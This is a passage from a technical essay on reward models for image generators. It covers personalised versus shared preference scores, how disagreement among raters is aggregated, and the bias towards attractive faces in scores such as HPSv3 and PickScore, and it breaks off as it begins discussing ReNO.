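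Suppose there are just two qualities, figurativeness and warm colour, and the population gives each a weight of 1. A rater with weights of −0.5 and 2 prefers abstract art, so she would be among the 28%. To compare her weights with the population's overall, we multiply them quality by quality and add the results, which gives 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × 2 = 1.5. This is positive, so she would not be among the 9.6%. A rater with weights of −2 and 1 gets −1 and would be in both groups.

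The same difference appears in real ratings of the EVA photographs. 29% of raters fell on the opposite side of the main direction because they preferred still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that most people liked, but none of them was opposed to the population overall.

The raters who preferred abstract art were part of a single-peaked distribution, not a separate group. The population's average was 0.62 standard deviations to the figurative side of neutral. A bell curve centred there would put about 27% of people on the abstract side, so ordinary variation around a mild shared preference is enough to explain the 28% who preferred abstract art.

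The size of this group also depends on who does the rating. Among the raters recruited by Hayashi and colleagues, who judged 2,345 of the same artworks, only 3.1% were opposed to the population overall, compared with 9.6% of the original raters. Personal weights also helped much less with the recruited raters. Having fewer raters does not explain this, because the gain in the original data stayed at 0.093 when Higashi cut it to 129 raters with 227 ratings each. The two groups differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, and he could not tell which of these differences mattered. His percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people in general prefer abstract art.

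Raters who reversed the common preference in art were no more likely than others to reverse it in fashion or landscapes. Higashi developed his explanation after seeing some of the data, and none of his datasets contains generated images.

### Personal scores for generated images

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) asked about 200 people to rate images from the generators FLUX.2 and Nano Banana using a slider. The researchers collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images. About 15 people rated each image, and each person rated 365 images on average. The researchers call both the dataset and the reward model they trained on it PAMELA.

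PAMELA's input includes the image, the prompt, the person's age and other personal details, and a list of numbers, learned during training, that represents her taste. For a new user, it compares her ratings of 15 images with those of people from training, finds the five whose tastes look most similar, and blends their lists.

Using 15 ratings from each of 27 new users, PAMELA predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for everyone, was right 64.3% of the time. Another test suggests that personalisation did not cause this two-point gain. The researchers trained a version of PAMELA without the taste lists and compared the two versions on PAMELA's images and on two older datasets of artworks and photographs. For new users, the version without the lists was more accurate, at 71.9% against 70.6%. PAMELA's advantage over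 HPSv3 may instead come from training on ratings from the same study.

A poor match between users could explain why the lists did harm. In one of Higashi's face datasets, predictions based on another person's taste summary were worse on average than predictions based on the population, while a person's own summary worked best. Blending the tastes of five people who only seem similar to a new user could make predictions worse in the same way.

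The lists did help with people whose ratings the model had trained on, raising accuracy from 71.2% to 73.1%. These users had typically given hundreds of ratings. Maerten and colleagues also tested PAMELA on pairs of images that two users had ranked in opposite orders. A score shared by all users is right about one of the two and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is 50%. PAMELA's was 61.4% for users in its training data and 55.2% for new ones.

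Next, they used the model to rewrite prompts for six of the users whose preferences it had learned. Each user compared images made for her with images made for the other five and with the generator's ordinary output. Images made for the person judging them had an Elo rating of 1065, compared with 1038 for those made for others and 1016 for ordinary ones. At these ratings, a user would prefer her own images to ordinary ones about 57% of the time, but to images made for someone else only about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over ordinary images came from changes that also suited the other users.

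### Personal scores from Pick-a-Pic users

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, report a larger gain with simpler data. They used the recorded picks of the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users. They started with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and moods, and compressed them into 50 dimensions. A neural network scores every image on each dimension, and a user's personal score is

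personal score = w₁ × dimension 1 + w₂ × dimension 2 + … + w₅₀ × dimension 50

The weights w differ between users and can be negative, as in Higashi's third model. Bai and colleagues fitted them to each user's recorded picks with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each user's weights consist of a common part, learned from everyone, and a personal deviation. The method penalises large deviations, so the weights of a user with few picks stay close to the common part.

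On 50 held-out pairs per user, personal weights predicted about 77% of picks, compared with 69.5% for weights shared by all users. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group, including the 66 users who had only 11 to 20 pairs left for training. If this holds up, a few minutes of clicking is enough to predict a person's picks noticeably better than an average score does.

The measured gain may be overstated. Pick-a-Pic keeps the winning image on screen, so a user may pick the same picture of a lighthouse over three rivals in a row. If two of those comparisons are used for training and the third for testing, weights fitted to the first two already favour that picture. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the pairs for each prompt together when splitting the data. Testing on prompts from a later session would show how much of the gain carries over to new pictures.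 The 631 users were also unusually keen, and occasional users may have less settled preferences.

We also don't know how close 77% is to the best possible result, because nobody has retested these users. If they repeated only about 65% of their picks, 77% would already be the maximum under the formula for the ceiling on accuracy.

Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to make new images. GPT-5.5, a language model given ten of each user's earlier choices, picked these over the ordinary output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0% of comparisons. The users never saw the images, so the result shows only that the images fit a language model's description of their taste.

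### Whether a personal score is closer to true preference

If true preference means actual choice, a personal score has a clear advantage because it can predict opposite answers for two users and does not have to average across people who want different things.

A personal score can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what she cares about. Bai and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who chose images by a known weighted mix of five existing scores, including PickScore and an aesthetic score. For one user, the true weights were 0.22 for PickScore and 0.11 for the aesthetic score, but the method estimated 0.44 and 0. It still predicted around 90% of the simulated users' new choices, because the five scores often favour the same image. When they don't, the estimated weights could favour images that the user would reject, and a generator tuned to the personal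 score might produce many of those.

A personal score may be worse than a common one under the other readings of true preference. If the designer with the anti-litter campaign often clicks on attractive pictures at a glance, a personal score will learn that habit more faithfully than a common score would, which may take it further from her informed preference or her purpose.

A defender can reply that this is a fault of the data. A personal score needs only a few dozen judgments, so developers could collect careful ones. They could ask the designer about twenty images she had tried to use, which would be impractical for a dataset of half a million comparisons. Neither Maerten and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tried this.

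Even with careful judgments, a model that no longer averaged the designer's taste with other people's would still average across her own purposes. Bai and colleagues give each user one set of weights for all her prompts, so her posters and birthday cards would share them. Developers could learn separate weights for each kind of task, but they would then need more judgments from her. Taste learned on one kind of image partly carries over to others. When Hayashi and colleagues trained models on people's ratings in one domain, such as art, and applied them to another, the best method achieved about 60% of the accuracy of a model trained on ratings in the new domain. Some of that accuracy may reflect taste that people share.

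A personal score also depends more on the person's consistency. In an average over thousands of people, random errors mostly cancel. With one person and twenty judgments, they do not. Suppose that people's true weights for some quality vary around the common weight with variance V, and that one judgment gives an estimate of a person's weight with error variance σ². After n judgments, her estimated weight has error variance σ²/n, while using the common weight for her has an average squared error of V. Her own estimate is better only when

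n > σ² / V

She must make more than 20 judgments before her own estimate beats the common weight if σ² is 20 times V, and more than 40 if she is noisier and σ² is 40 times V.

A user's own estimate can be combined with the common weight. The best combination gives her estimate a share of V / (V + σ²/n) and the common weight the rest. With σ² at 20 times V, her estimate counts for half after 20 judgments and for about 83% after 100. The penalty in Bai and colleagues' method has a similar effect. This deals with random error but not with repeated mistakes. If a user habitually overlooks extra fingers, the model treats that habit as part of her taste.

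The formula also explains why personal scores help some people more than others. In one of Higashi's face datasets, the quarter of participants with the most consistent judgments gained 0.053 in correlation, and the least consistent quarter gained 0.020. Where tastes differ little, V is small and even many judgments may not help. This fits the SCUT-FBP5500 faces, where personal weights brought no clear gain even with 500 ratings per person.

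The last worry is that a score fitted to a user's first week of picks may limit what she sees from then on, and so fix a taste that would have changed. Some indirect evidence suggests that early estimates go out of date. Higashi compared summaries of how people perceived faces, based on a task in which they grouped faces by apparent personality. Summaries from the same session agreed at 0.77, but those from different days at only 0.49. Some of this drop could be noise, and the task did not measure liking.

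A common score also fixes the taste of the people who supplied its training data. Updating it takes a new dataset, whereas a developer could refit a personal score every month from a few dozen new picks and give old ones less weight. The new picks can reveal a change in a user's taste only if the app sometimes shows her images that her old score would have ranked low.

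## What one score does with raters who disagree

Most developers combine many people's judgments into one score rather than fitting a score to each user, so they have to decide how to treat image pairs on which raters disagree. The right treatment depends on why the raters disagree.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a rater in a hurry clicks the wrong image or overlooks a sixth finger. Asking more people helps, as long as their mistakes are independent. If each rater picks the better image 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 98%.

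In other pairs, the two images are about equally good, so each pick is nearly a coin toss. More raters only confirm that the pair is close, but this is useful to know because a single pick looks the same in the training data as a firm preference.

Raters can also understand the task differently. Zhang and colleagues show two river scenes, one more beautiful and the other closer to the prompt, which asked for two boats. Raters who think they are judging beauty pick the first, while those who think they are judging accuracy pick the second. Adding raters would show which interpretation is more common, but that wouldn't make it the right one. Clearer instructions can help, as can asking about each quality separately.

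People like different things. Suppose 55% of people prefer polished images and 45% prefer rough ones. A majority of nine raters will favour the polished image about 62% of the time, and a majority of a thousand almost always will. The larger panel shows more reliably what most people prefer, but about 45% of its members still prefer the rough image.

Pick-a-Pic and the training part of HPD v2 have only one rater per pair, so a developer cannot see disagreement between raters. With nine raters she can see a five-to-four split, but any of the four causes could produce it. A retest would help her separate lasting tastes from careless picks and coin tosses, and she could ask the raters for their reasons.

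### How often raters agree

Several teams have measured how much raters agree about generated images. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset in which three people rated each of about 18,000 images from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

| Dataset | Who judged | Measured agreement |
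|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues | Annotators and the researchers themselves, on 778 pairs | Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, two researchers on 71.2% |
| HPD v2, Wu and colleagues | Ten annotators for each group of test images | 61.6% to 93.1%, depending on which two generators made the images |
| RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues | Three raters per image | All three gave the same rating about 25% of the time, and ratings within one point of each other about 85% of the time |
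| HPDv3, Ma and colleagues | 9 to 19 raters per pair | An average "convergence" of 76.5% |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the datasets, because agreement depends heavily on which images people compare. In HPD v2, annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an older and weaker generator. Wu and colleagues found that, across generators, annotators agreed less when two generators were similar in quality. A dataset with many lopsided pairs will therefore show high agreement even if its raters are no more careful or alike than other raters.

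The agreement expected by chance also differs. Two people who pick between two images at random agree half the time. For three people using a five-point scale, chance agreement depends on how the ratings are distributed. If half of all ratings were 3, a fifth were 2, a fifth were 4 and the rest were split evenly between 1 and 5, three people rating at random in those proportions would land within one point of each other 58% of the time. With that distribution, the 85% agreement in RichHF-18K would be only 27 points above chance.

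The term "convergence" is also ambiguous. If it means the share of raters who side with the majority, 76.5% implies that two randomly chosen raters agree on about 64% of pairs. If it means agreement between two raters, the majority's share is about 86%. Ma and colleagues report a convergence of 59.9% for HPD v2, which is lower than the lowest agreement Wu and colleagues report for any two generators. The two teams must have used different measures or different pairs, so the rise from 59.9% to 76.5% does not show how much more the newer raters agreed by Wu and colleagues' measure.

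Teams also choose their raters partly by how much they agree with other raters or with the researchers. Zhang and colleagues began with 210 people and disqualified those whose trial judgments often differed from the majority's. Xu and colleagues chose ImageReward's test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. High agreement among raters selected this way is weak evidence of how much people in general agree.

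Figures from ImageRewardDB suggest that part of the disagreement is noise. A single annotator agreed with a researcher on 65.3% of pairs, while the majority of annotators agreed with a researcher on 73.4%, as expected if averaging cancelled some mistakes. But both figures vary widely. Xu and colleagues also report that individual annotators agreed with that majority on only 53.9% of pairs, and it is hard to see how annotators could agree with their own majority less often than with one another.

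### How a narrow majority can decide every image

Suppose a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to a group in which 55% of people prefer polished images to rough ones. The polished image's score will be higher by the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. This small lead correctly predicts that the polished image will get 55% of the votes. But if the developer selects the image with the highest score, the polished one will win every time, even though 45% of people prefer the rough one.

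Best-of-n selection picks the image with the highest score, whether it leads by 0.2 or by 5. Suppose a generator makes polished and rough images equally often, they differ in nothing else, and the polished ones score higher. If it makes nine images and the app shows the top-scoring one, the user sees a polished image 99.8% of the time.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. The best possible result multiplies the original odds of a polished image by exp(0.2/β), where β is again the penalty for drifting from the original generator. With β at 1, the tuned generator makes 55% polished images, the same as the vote. With β at 0.1 it makes 88%, and with β at 0.02 more than 99.9%. The votes do not determine β, so how often the tuned generator makes the images the minority prefers depends on the value the developer chooses.

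One could defend making every image polished. If the app knows nothing about a user, a polished image has a 55% chance of being the kind she prefers, while a random mix of 55% polished and 45% rough images would match her taste only 50.5% of the time. But the same 45% of people then always get the kind they don't prefer, and they may lose more than the majority gains.

Pairwise comparisons record which image a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 55% of raters prefer polished images and enjoy them one point more than rough ones, while the other 45% prefer rough images and enjoy them three points more than polished ones. Rough images would then give raters 0.8 points more enjoyment on average (0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 1), but polished images would still win 55% of the comparisons.

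### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. The reward model has to combine judgments made in all these contexts into one number, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out the rule it follows.

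Suppose five raters compare images A, B and C. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third. The votes are:

- A against B: 3 to 2
- A against C: 3 to 2
- B against C: 5 to 0

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other images. But B has the most wins, with 2 against A and 5 against C, for a total of 7. A has 6, 3 against each of the others, and C has 2. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best when B's score is about 0.3 above A's and 1.5 above C's. It therefore predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although three of the five raters preferred A.

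Ranking options by their average chance of beating the others is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference training ranks options in this order when raters disagree because of hidden context. Equivalently, each option's place depends on its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, so B does well because nobody ranks it last.

That may be a good reason to choose B, since two of the five raters like A least. But B's lead over A depends on C. Without C in the dataset, A would lead B by 0.4. Similarly, adding a weak third generator to a dataset could change which of the first two scores higher, even if nobody's opinion of them had changed.

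The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's three supporters pretended to like B least, the wins would be 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A would come first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who want a generator to favour their own style might.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair and a model that can give each option any score. Image datasets break these assumptions. Pick-a-Pic, for example, keeps the winning image on screen, so winning images are compared more often. A real reward model also has to generalise from one image to similar ones. The result therefore describes a tendency in such models more than their exact behaviour.

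Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank options by their average value to people if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Carelessness and passing moods may come close to meeting this condition, but differences in taste do not, because they depend on the kind of image.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. Options from 0.8 upwards were valued at twice their number in half of the judgments and at nothing in the other half. Each option's average value therefore equalled its number, and the option at 1 was the best on average. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option at 1 level with one that everybody values at 0.45. A single score can thus favour something that everyone finds mediocre over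 something that half of people love.

Better training on the same comparisons could not reliably fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Ratings would carry some information about strength of preference, but raters use rating scales differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that following average values could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

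### Removing disagreement before training

Ma and colleagues removed much of the disagreement from HPDv3 before training HPSv3 on it, by filtering first the raters and then the pairs.

Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images to create a test for prospective raters. Each applicant judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16. The artists reached a convergence of 80%. If this means that a typical artist agreed with the group on 80% of pairs, she would have failed the test about 37% of the time. An applicant who agreed with the artists on 70% of pairs would fail about 76% of the time, whether she had judged the other 30% carelessly or had looked closely and had a different preference.

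Wu and colleagues tested applicants for HPD v2 in a way that could distinguish careless raters from those who had reasons to disagree. They compared each applicant's rankings with those of quality checkers, but could still hire someone who often disagreed if she explained her decisions well, which a careless rater would find hard to do.

Ma and colleagues' second filter was the 95% confidence threshold for pairs. Confidence differs from the share of votes. In one of their examples, the confidence was 0.98 when eight of nine raters chose the same image.

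The case for these filters is that they remove bad labels. A pair that passes probably differs in something most people can see, such as a mangled hand, and a reward model can learn more from it than from a pair labeled almost at random. Some evidence suggests that the filtered data also helps predict ordinary users' choices. HPSv3 matched 72.8% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic's test set, compared with 70.6% for the same design trained only on Pick-a-Pic data. But the full training set also differed in size and variety, so the gain may not come from the filters. Training the same model on HPDv3 with and without the filters would test this more directly.

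The case against filtering for agreement is that pairs on which people's tastes differ are among the least likely to pass. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pair passes if at least eight of nine raters agree. A pair that 90% of people would judge the same way passes 77% of the time. A pair that splits people 55 to 45 passes about 5% of the time, and when it does, the polished image wins 81% of the time. A model trained on the pairs that pass would put the polished image 1.4 points ahead instead of 0.2, making a nearly even split look like a strong common preference.

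The filtered pairs made up 652,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs. Another 620,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and Midjourney, where one person's choice could enter the data without eight others agreeing. These pairs bring back some preferences that raters disagree on, but the reward model still has to combine them into one score.

### What a spread can restore

HPSv3 is trained to give each image a mean score and a spread, to allow for doubtful labels. Compared with an ordinary loss on the same data, this raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and by 0.1 to 0.7 points on three other test sets. Pick-a-Pic has one user's pick per pair, so one would expect many doubtful labels there, but a single comparison cannot show that they explain the larger gain.

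A wide spread can keep the model from being overconfident about a pair. It cannot recover disagreement that a filter has removed, because the spread is learned from the pairs that remain. It also does not show why people disagreed, since careless raters and divided tastes can both widen it.

A spread does not protect the minority either when a developer tunes a generator to the mean score. If 55% of raters prefer the polished image, the model can fit the votes equally well with means 0.2 apart and no spread, or with means one point apart and a standard deviation of about 5.5 for each image. The polished image has the higher mean in both cases, so the generator moves towards polish.

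### Choosing one taste on purpose

In 2025, the company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator it designed to avoid the glossy "AI look". The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the model "opinionated". Krea's own post, which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes at length, argues that developers should not tune a generator to a "global" preference.

Krea distinguishes aesthetics from goals that have a right answer, such as correct anatomy, readable text and following the prompt. More data from more people helps with those goals, but Krea calls mixing different aesthetic tastes "almost adversarial". In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a generator to please either of them, but merging their judgments gives a preference that is "not biased enough to make either party happy".

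According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), which summarises the post, Krea blames such mixing for simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a much narrower range of colour grading. Krea recommends choosing a clear artistic direction instead, and reports that fewer than a million very good examples were enough for strong results.

The Borda count shows how a merged score could produce the blandness that Krea describes. If everyone finds a soft, symmetrical image acceptable and bolder images divide people, the soft image can get the highest score. But merging does not always produce a compromise. Suppose 55% of raters rank a polished image first, a plain one second and a rough one third, and 45% rank them in the opposite order. An image's average chance of beating another is then 55% for the polished image, 50% for the plain one and 45% for the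 rough one, so the merged ranking is the same as the majority's.

Krea's explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. The AI look could come from a compromise between tastes, from a narrow majority, or from faults in the data and the scores. To isolate the effect of combining tastes, a developer could tune separate copies of a generator on the judgments of two groups of raters and a third copy on the combined judgments, then have both groups compare the results.

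An opinionated generator still has one default look for everybody, but a small team has chosen it. A user who dislikes that look is no better off than before. This matters less if she can choose among several generators with different looks, and more if one generator is built into software she has to use.

Krea later took a different approach and designed Krea 2 to cover many styles. Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. Krea 2 users can supply reference images, set how strongly each should influence the result and mix them. A language model, trained to encourage variety, expands short prompts into more detailed visual directions. Users can then settle with their own examples some questions of taste that a single score would settle by majority, but they have to know roughly what they want or be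 willing to explore.

### Scores that keep the disagreement

A developer can try to predict disagreement instead of removing it or taking one side. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible values for each option. One version uses a mean and a spread, much like HPSv3. Another assigns a probability to each of several possible values, so it can represent an option that many people love, many hate and few feel neutral about, which a bell curve cannot do because it has only one peak.

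Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on chatbot answers. Some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model was not given this information. In the version that predicts a mean and spread, the share of variation the model could attribute to the answers themselves was 0.89 for helpfulness judgments and 0.77 for harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when the two were combined, a sign that a hidden factor was dividing the judgments. The version with several possible values showed the same pattern.

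They then scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. With the several-value version, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13.4% of test cases, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. For images, the same rule might help a generator avoid pictures that some people find repellent, but it would also penalise bold pictures that divide people, which could make the blandness worse.

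When raters disagree because they care about different criteria, a model can score each criterion separately. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, MPS, takes a criterion as input along with the prompt and the image. For aesthetics, the input is a list of words such as "light", "color" and "clarity", which direct the model towards the relevant parts of the prompt. Scoring criteria separately need not make the overall prediction worse. In Ma and colleagues' tests, MPS predicted 83.5% of the choices in HPD v2's test set, about the same as HPS v2's 83.3%, although HPS v2 had trained on HPD v2 and MPS had not. However, MPS averages three raters on every criterion, so it still gives an image the same beauty score for two people who disagree about its beauty.

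Group-specific scores would account for disagreement among raters by fitting one set of scores to people who like polished images and another to people who like rough ones. These scores would be less tailored than personal ones, but each group supplies more data than one person could. Bai and colleagues' personal scores predicted picks better than a common set of weights did, so group scores may do so too.

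The groups are hard to find. In Higashi's data, people who prefer abstract art were one side of a continuous range, so any boundary between them and the rest would have been arbitrary. Age and nationality are easy to record but may not predict taste well. Groups make more sense where members share a stake in the image. For example, disability organisations judging how generators portray their own communities may notice errors that most other raters would miss.

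Once a developer has a score for each group, she must still decide how to combine them for a generator that serves everyone. One option is to maximise the score of whichever group does worst. Suppose 70% of users rate polished images 10 and rough ones 2, the other 30% do the reverse, and everyone rates plain images 7. Polished images have the highest average, 7.6, but leave the minority at 2. Maximising the lowest group score would mean making plain images instead.

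This rule needs scores that can be compared between groups, which pairwise comparisons do not provide. If the developer added 6 to all of the minority's scores, they would still predict the same choices. But polished images would now score 8 for the minority and 10 for the majority, while plain images would still score only 7 for the majority, so the rule would switch to polished images. The developer could avoid this by measuring how often each group prefers the tuned generator to the original, which puts all groups on the same scale. She would still have to decide how large a group must be to steer the generator for everyone, because a small group's judgments are few and noisy.

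An app that shows several images at once can avoid part of this choice. If it picks two images by a common score, both may be polished, whereas showing one of each kind gives every user an image she likes. To choose such a set, a developer has to know whether the same people like both images. A separate range of values for each image does not contain that information, so she needs data that links each pick to a rater, as Pick-a-Pic's does.

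## What the scores reward besides what raters were asked

A tendency that nearly all raters share doesn't show up as disagreement in their votes. If most people rank pictures of good-looking people higher, their answers to a question about image quality will partly reflect how attractive the people in the pictures are. Asking more people won't correct this, and filtering for agreement, as HPDv3 does, keeps these answers.

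### Where a bias can come from

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to portraits of attractive people, although its raters were asked to judge only how well each image was made. The raters may have caused this by ranking attractive faces higher among equally well-made pictures.

The choice of raters, prompts and images can produce the same result even if no rater cares about faces. Suppose raters look only at hands, and a new generator wins 80% of its comparisons with an old one because it draws hands better. In 70% of the pairs, the new generator's face is also more attractive. If hand quality and facial attractiveness are otherwise unrelated, the image with the more attractive face wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these picks could learn to reward attractive faces.

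The tendency may also come from the pretrained model on which the reward model is built. CLIP, for example, has learned from captioned pictures what kind of person usually appears with a word such as "doctor". Preference training adjusts such associations but doesn't necessarily erase them.

| Source of the bias | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Raters' judgments | People favour one image in pairs that match in everything they were asked to judge |
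| Choice of raters, prompts and images | The bias shrinks when developers retrain on other raters or on a more balanced set of images |
| Pretrained base | The base shows the same bias before preference training, and training on different labels does not remove it |

Several of these causes can act at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

### Attractive faces in a ranking of image quality

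In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested raters' judgments directly. Forty-seven people each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed a generator had made every face, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Some participants were asked to rank the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they all rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

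A generated face may look attractive because the generator drew it well, so Mannering and colleagues compared how attractive each participant found the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, whether they were asked to judge fidelity or aesthetics. If attractiveness were unrelated to the rankings, results this strong would occur by chance in fewer than two studies in a thousand (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics).

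The tendency was stronger among participants who ranked by aesthetics (p = 0.028). Photographs of people who looked trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence for this was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference. Psychologists call it the "halo effect" when people credit someone attractive with other good qualities, such as kindness or competence. Participants in this study seem to have judged the photographs of attractive people more favorably as well.

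The sample was small, and comparing the two instructions splits it in half, so the effect of wording needs to be tested again with more people. The participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and putting a face first may have led them to find it more attractive. The photographs were not matched, and soft light and a good photographer can improve both the face and the picture, so the participants may have been partly right about quality. Mannering and colleagues checked that the dataset's labels did not mark any of the photographs as blurry, but blur is only one kind of flaw. A stricter test would use two versions of the same photograph and have other people rate the faces.

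### What attractive faces could do to a leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the same rankings to simulate an Elo leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and generated faces. From each set of four, they entered the less attractive real photograph and the more attractive generated face. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of the time. When they instead entered the more attractive real photograph and the less attractive generated face, the real photographs led by only 12 points.

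The generated faces were 34 points more attractive than the real ones in the simulation they won, while the real faces were only 10 points more attractive in the other. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead if both sets were equally attractive. Two results are not enough to establish that line, but they give no sign that participants saw the real photographs as better images. The simulations therefore suggest that attractiveness can determine which image people prefer when the images look about equally good. They are weaker evidence that an attractive face can outweigh flaws that people notice.

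Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to bring out the effect, so they describe the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measurement of any existing one. On a public site, many prompts do not ask for a person. But if one generator's default faces are much more attractive than another's, the votes it wins on portrait prompts could raise its overall rating.

### The same tendency in the scores

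To test whether reward models have the same tendency, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ faces and used an editing model to change one attribute at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness. They made four edits of varying strength to each face for each of 40 attributes, producing 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly each attribute's edits correlated with the score. HPS v2.1 in the table is an updated version of HPS v2.

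| Score | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness, level with a pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly linked to CLIP's scores before preference training. PickScore and HPS v2.1 both started from CLIP, so their strong link with attractiveness probably came from training on comparisons. The raters may have favoured attractive faces, or such faces may have appeared more often in images that were better for other reasons.

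The editing model may have changed other things along with attractiveness, including image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored real photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real images. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in each of two datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. In a regression that drops the weakest attributes first as its penalty rises, attractiveness lasted until the penalty reached 0.63, and the next attribute, wearing a hat, lasted until 0.25.

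The correlation usually weakened when a language model wrote a more detailed caption for each edited face, but it disappeared only for ImageReward. When a caption describes the picture, the reward model's score also depends on how well the image matches those details.

The wording of the original instructions may explain why ImageReward differs from the rest. ImageRewardDB's guidelines put less weight on personal taste than Pick-a-Pic's, and its annotators had to rate several qualities before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. In the user study, participants who took longer showed less of the tendency, though this could be chance. But ImageReward also differs in its base model, raters and images. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could collect judgments of the same pairs under both sets of instructions and train the same base model on each set of judgments.

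Tuning a generator on these scores changes the people it draws. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the average face became more attractive, and the faces also became younger and more often female. When the researchers instead optimised 300 individual portraits for HPS v2.1, a classifier's label changed from male to female in 61 of them and from female to male in three.

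### Taking attractiveness out of a score

Mannering and colleagues also propose a correction, which a developer applies after the reward model has scored an image:

adjusted score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

A separate model, trained on people's labels for real photographs, estimates how attractive the face is. The developer then looks for the β₀ and β₁ that minimise

(adjusted score − score)² + λ × mutual information

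Mutual information is zero when a face's attractiveness doesn't help predict its adjusted score. The squared term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. If attractive faces score too high, β₀ comes out negative.

They tested the correction on 50,000 faces from five generators, using four of the scores. For each generator, they set β₀ and β₁ on 1,000 images and checked the correction on the other 9,000. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all combinations of generator and score, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

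These results show that a developer can easily weaken the link between attractiveness and score, but they don't show that the adjusted scores measure quality better. A face can look unattractive because the generator drew one eye higher than the other, and the formula raises that face's score along with those of well-drawn plain faces. A developer could test whether the adjusted scores are better by asking people to judge only fidelity in pairs of images that the original and adjusted scores rank differently. Mannering and colleagues want a score to depend on attractiveness when the prompt asks for it, so a developer would have to switch the correction off for those prompts.

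### How optimisation changes the people in a picture

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how reward models affect the apparent gender and race of people in generated images. They used ReNO, a method that changes the random noise the generator starts from but not the generator itself. At each of 100 steps, ReNO makes a small change to the noise, calculated to raise the score. The prompt stays the same, so the score and the generator determine what changes in the picture.

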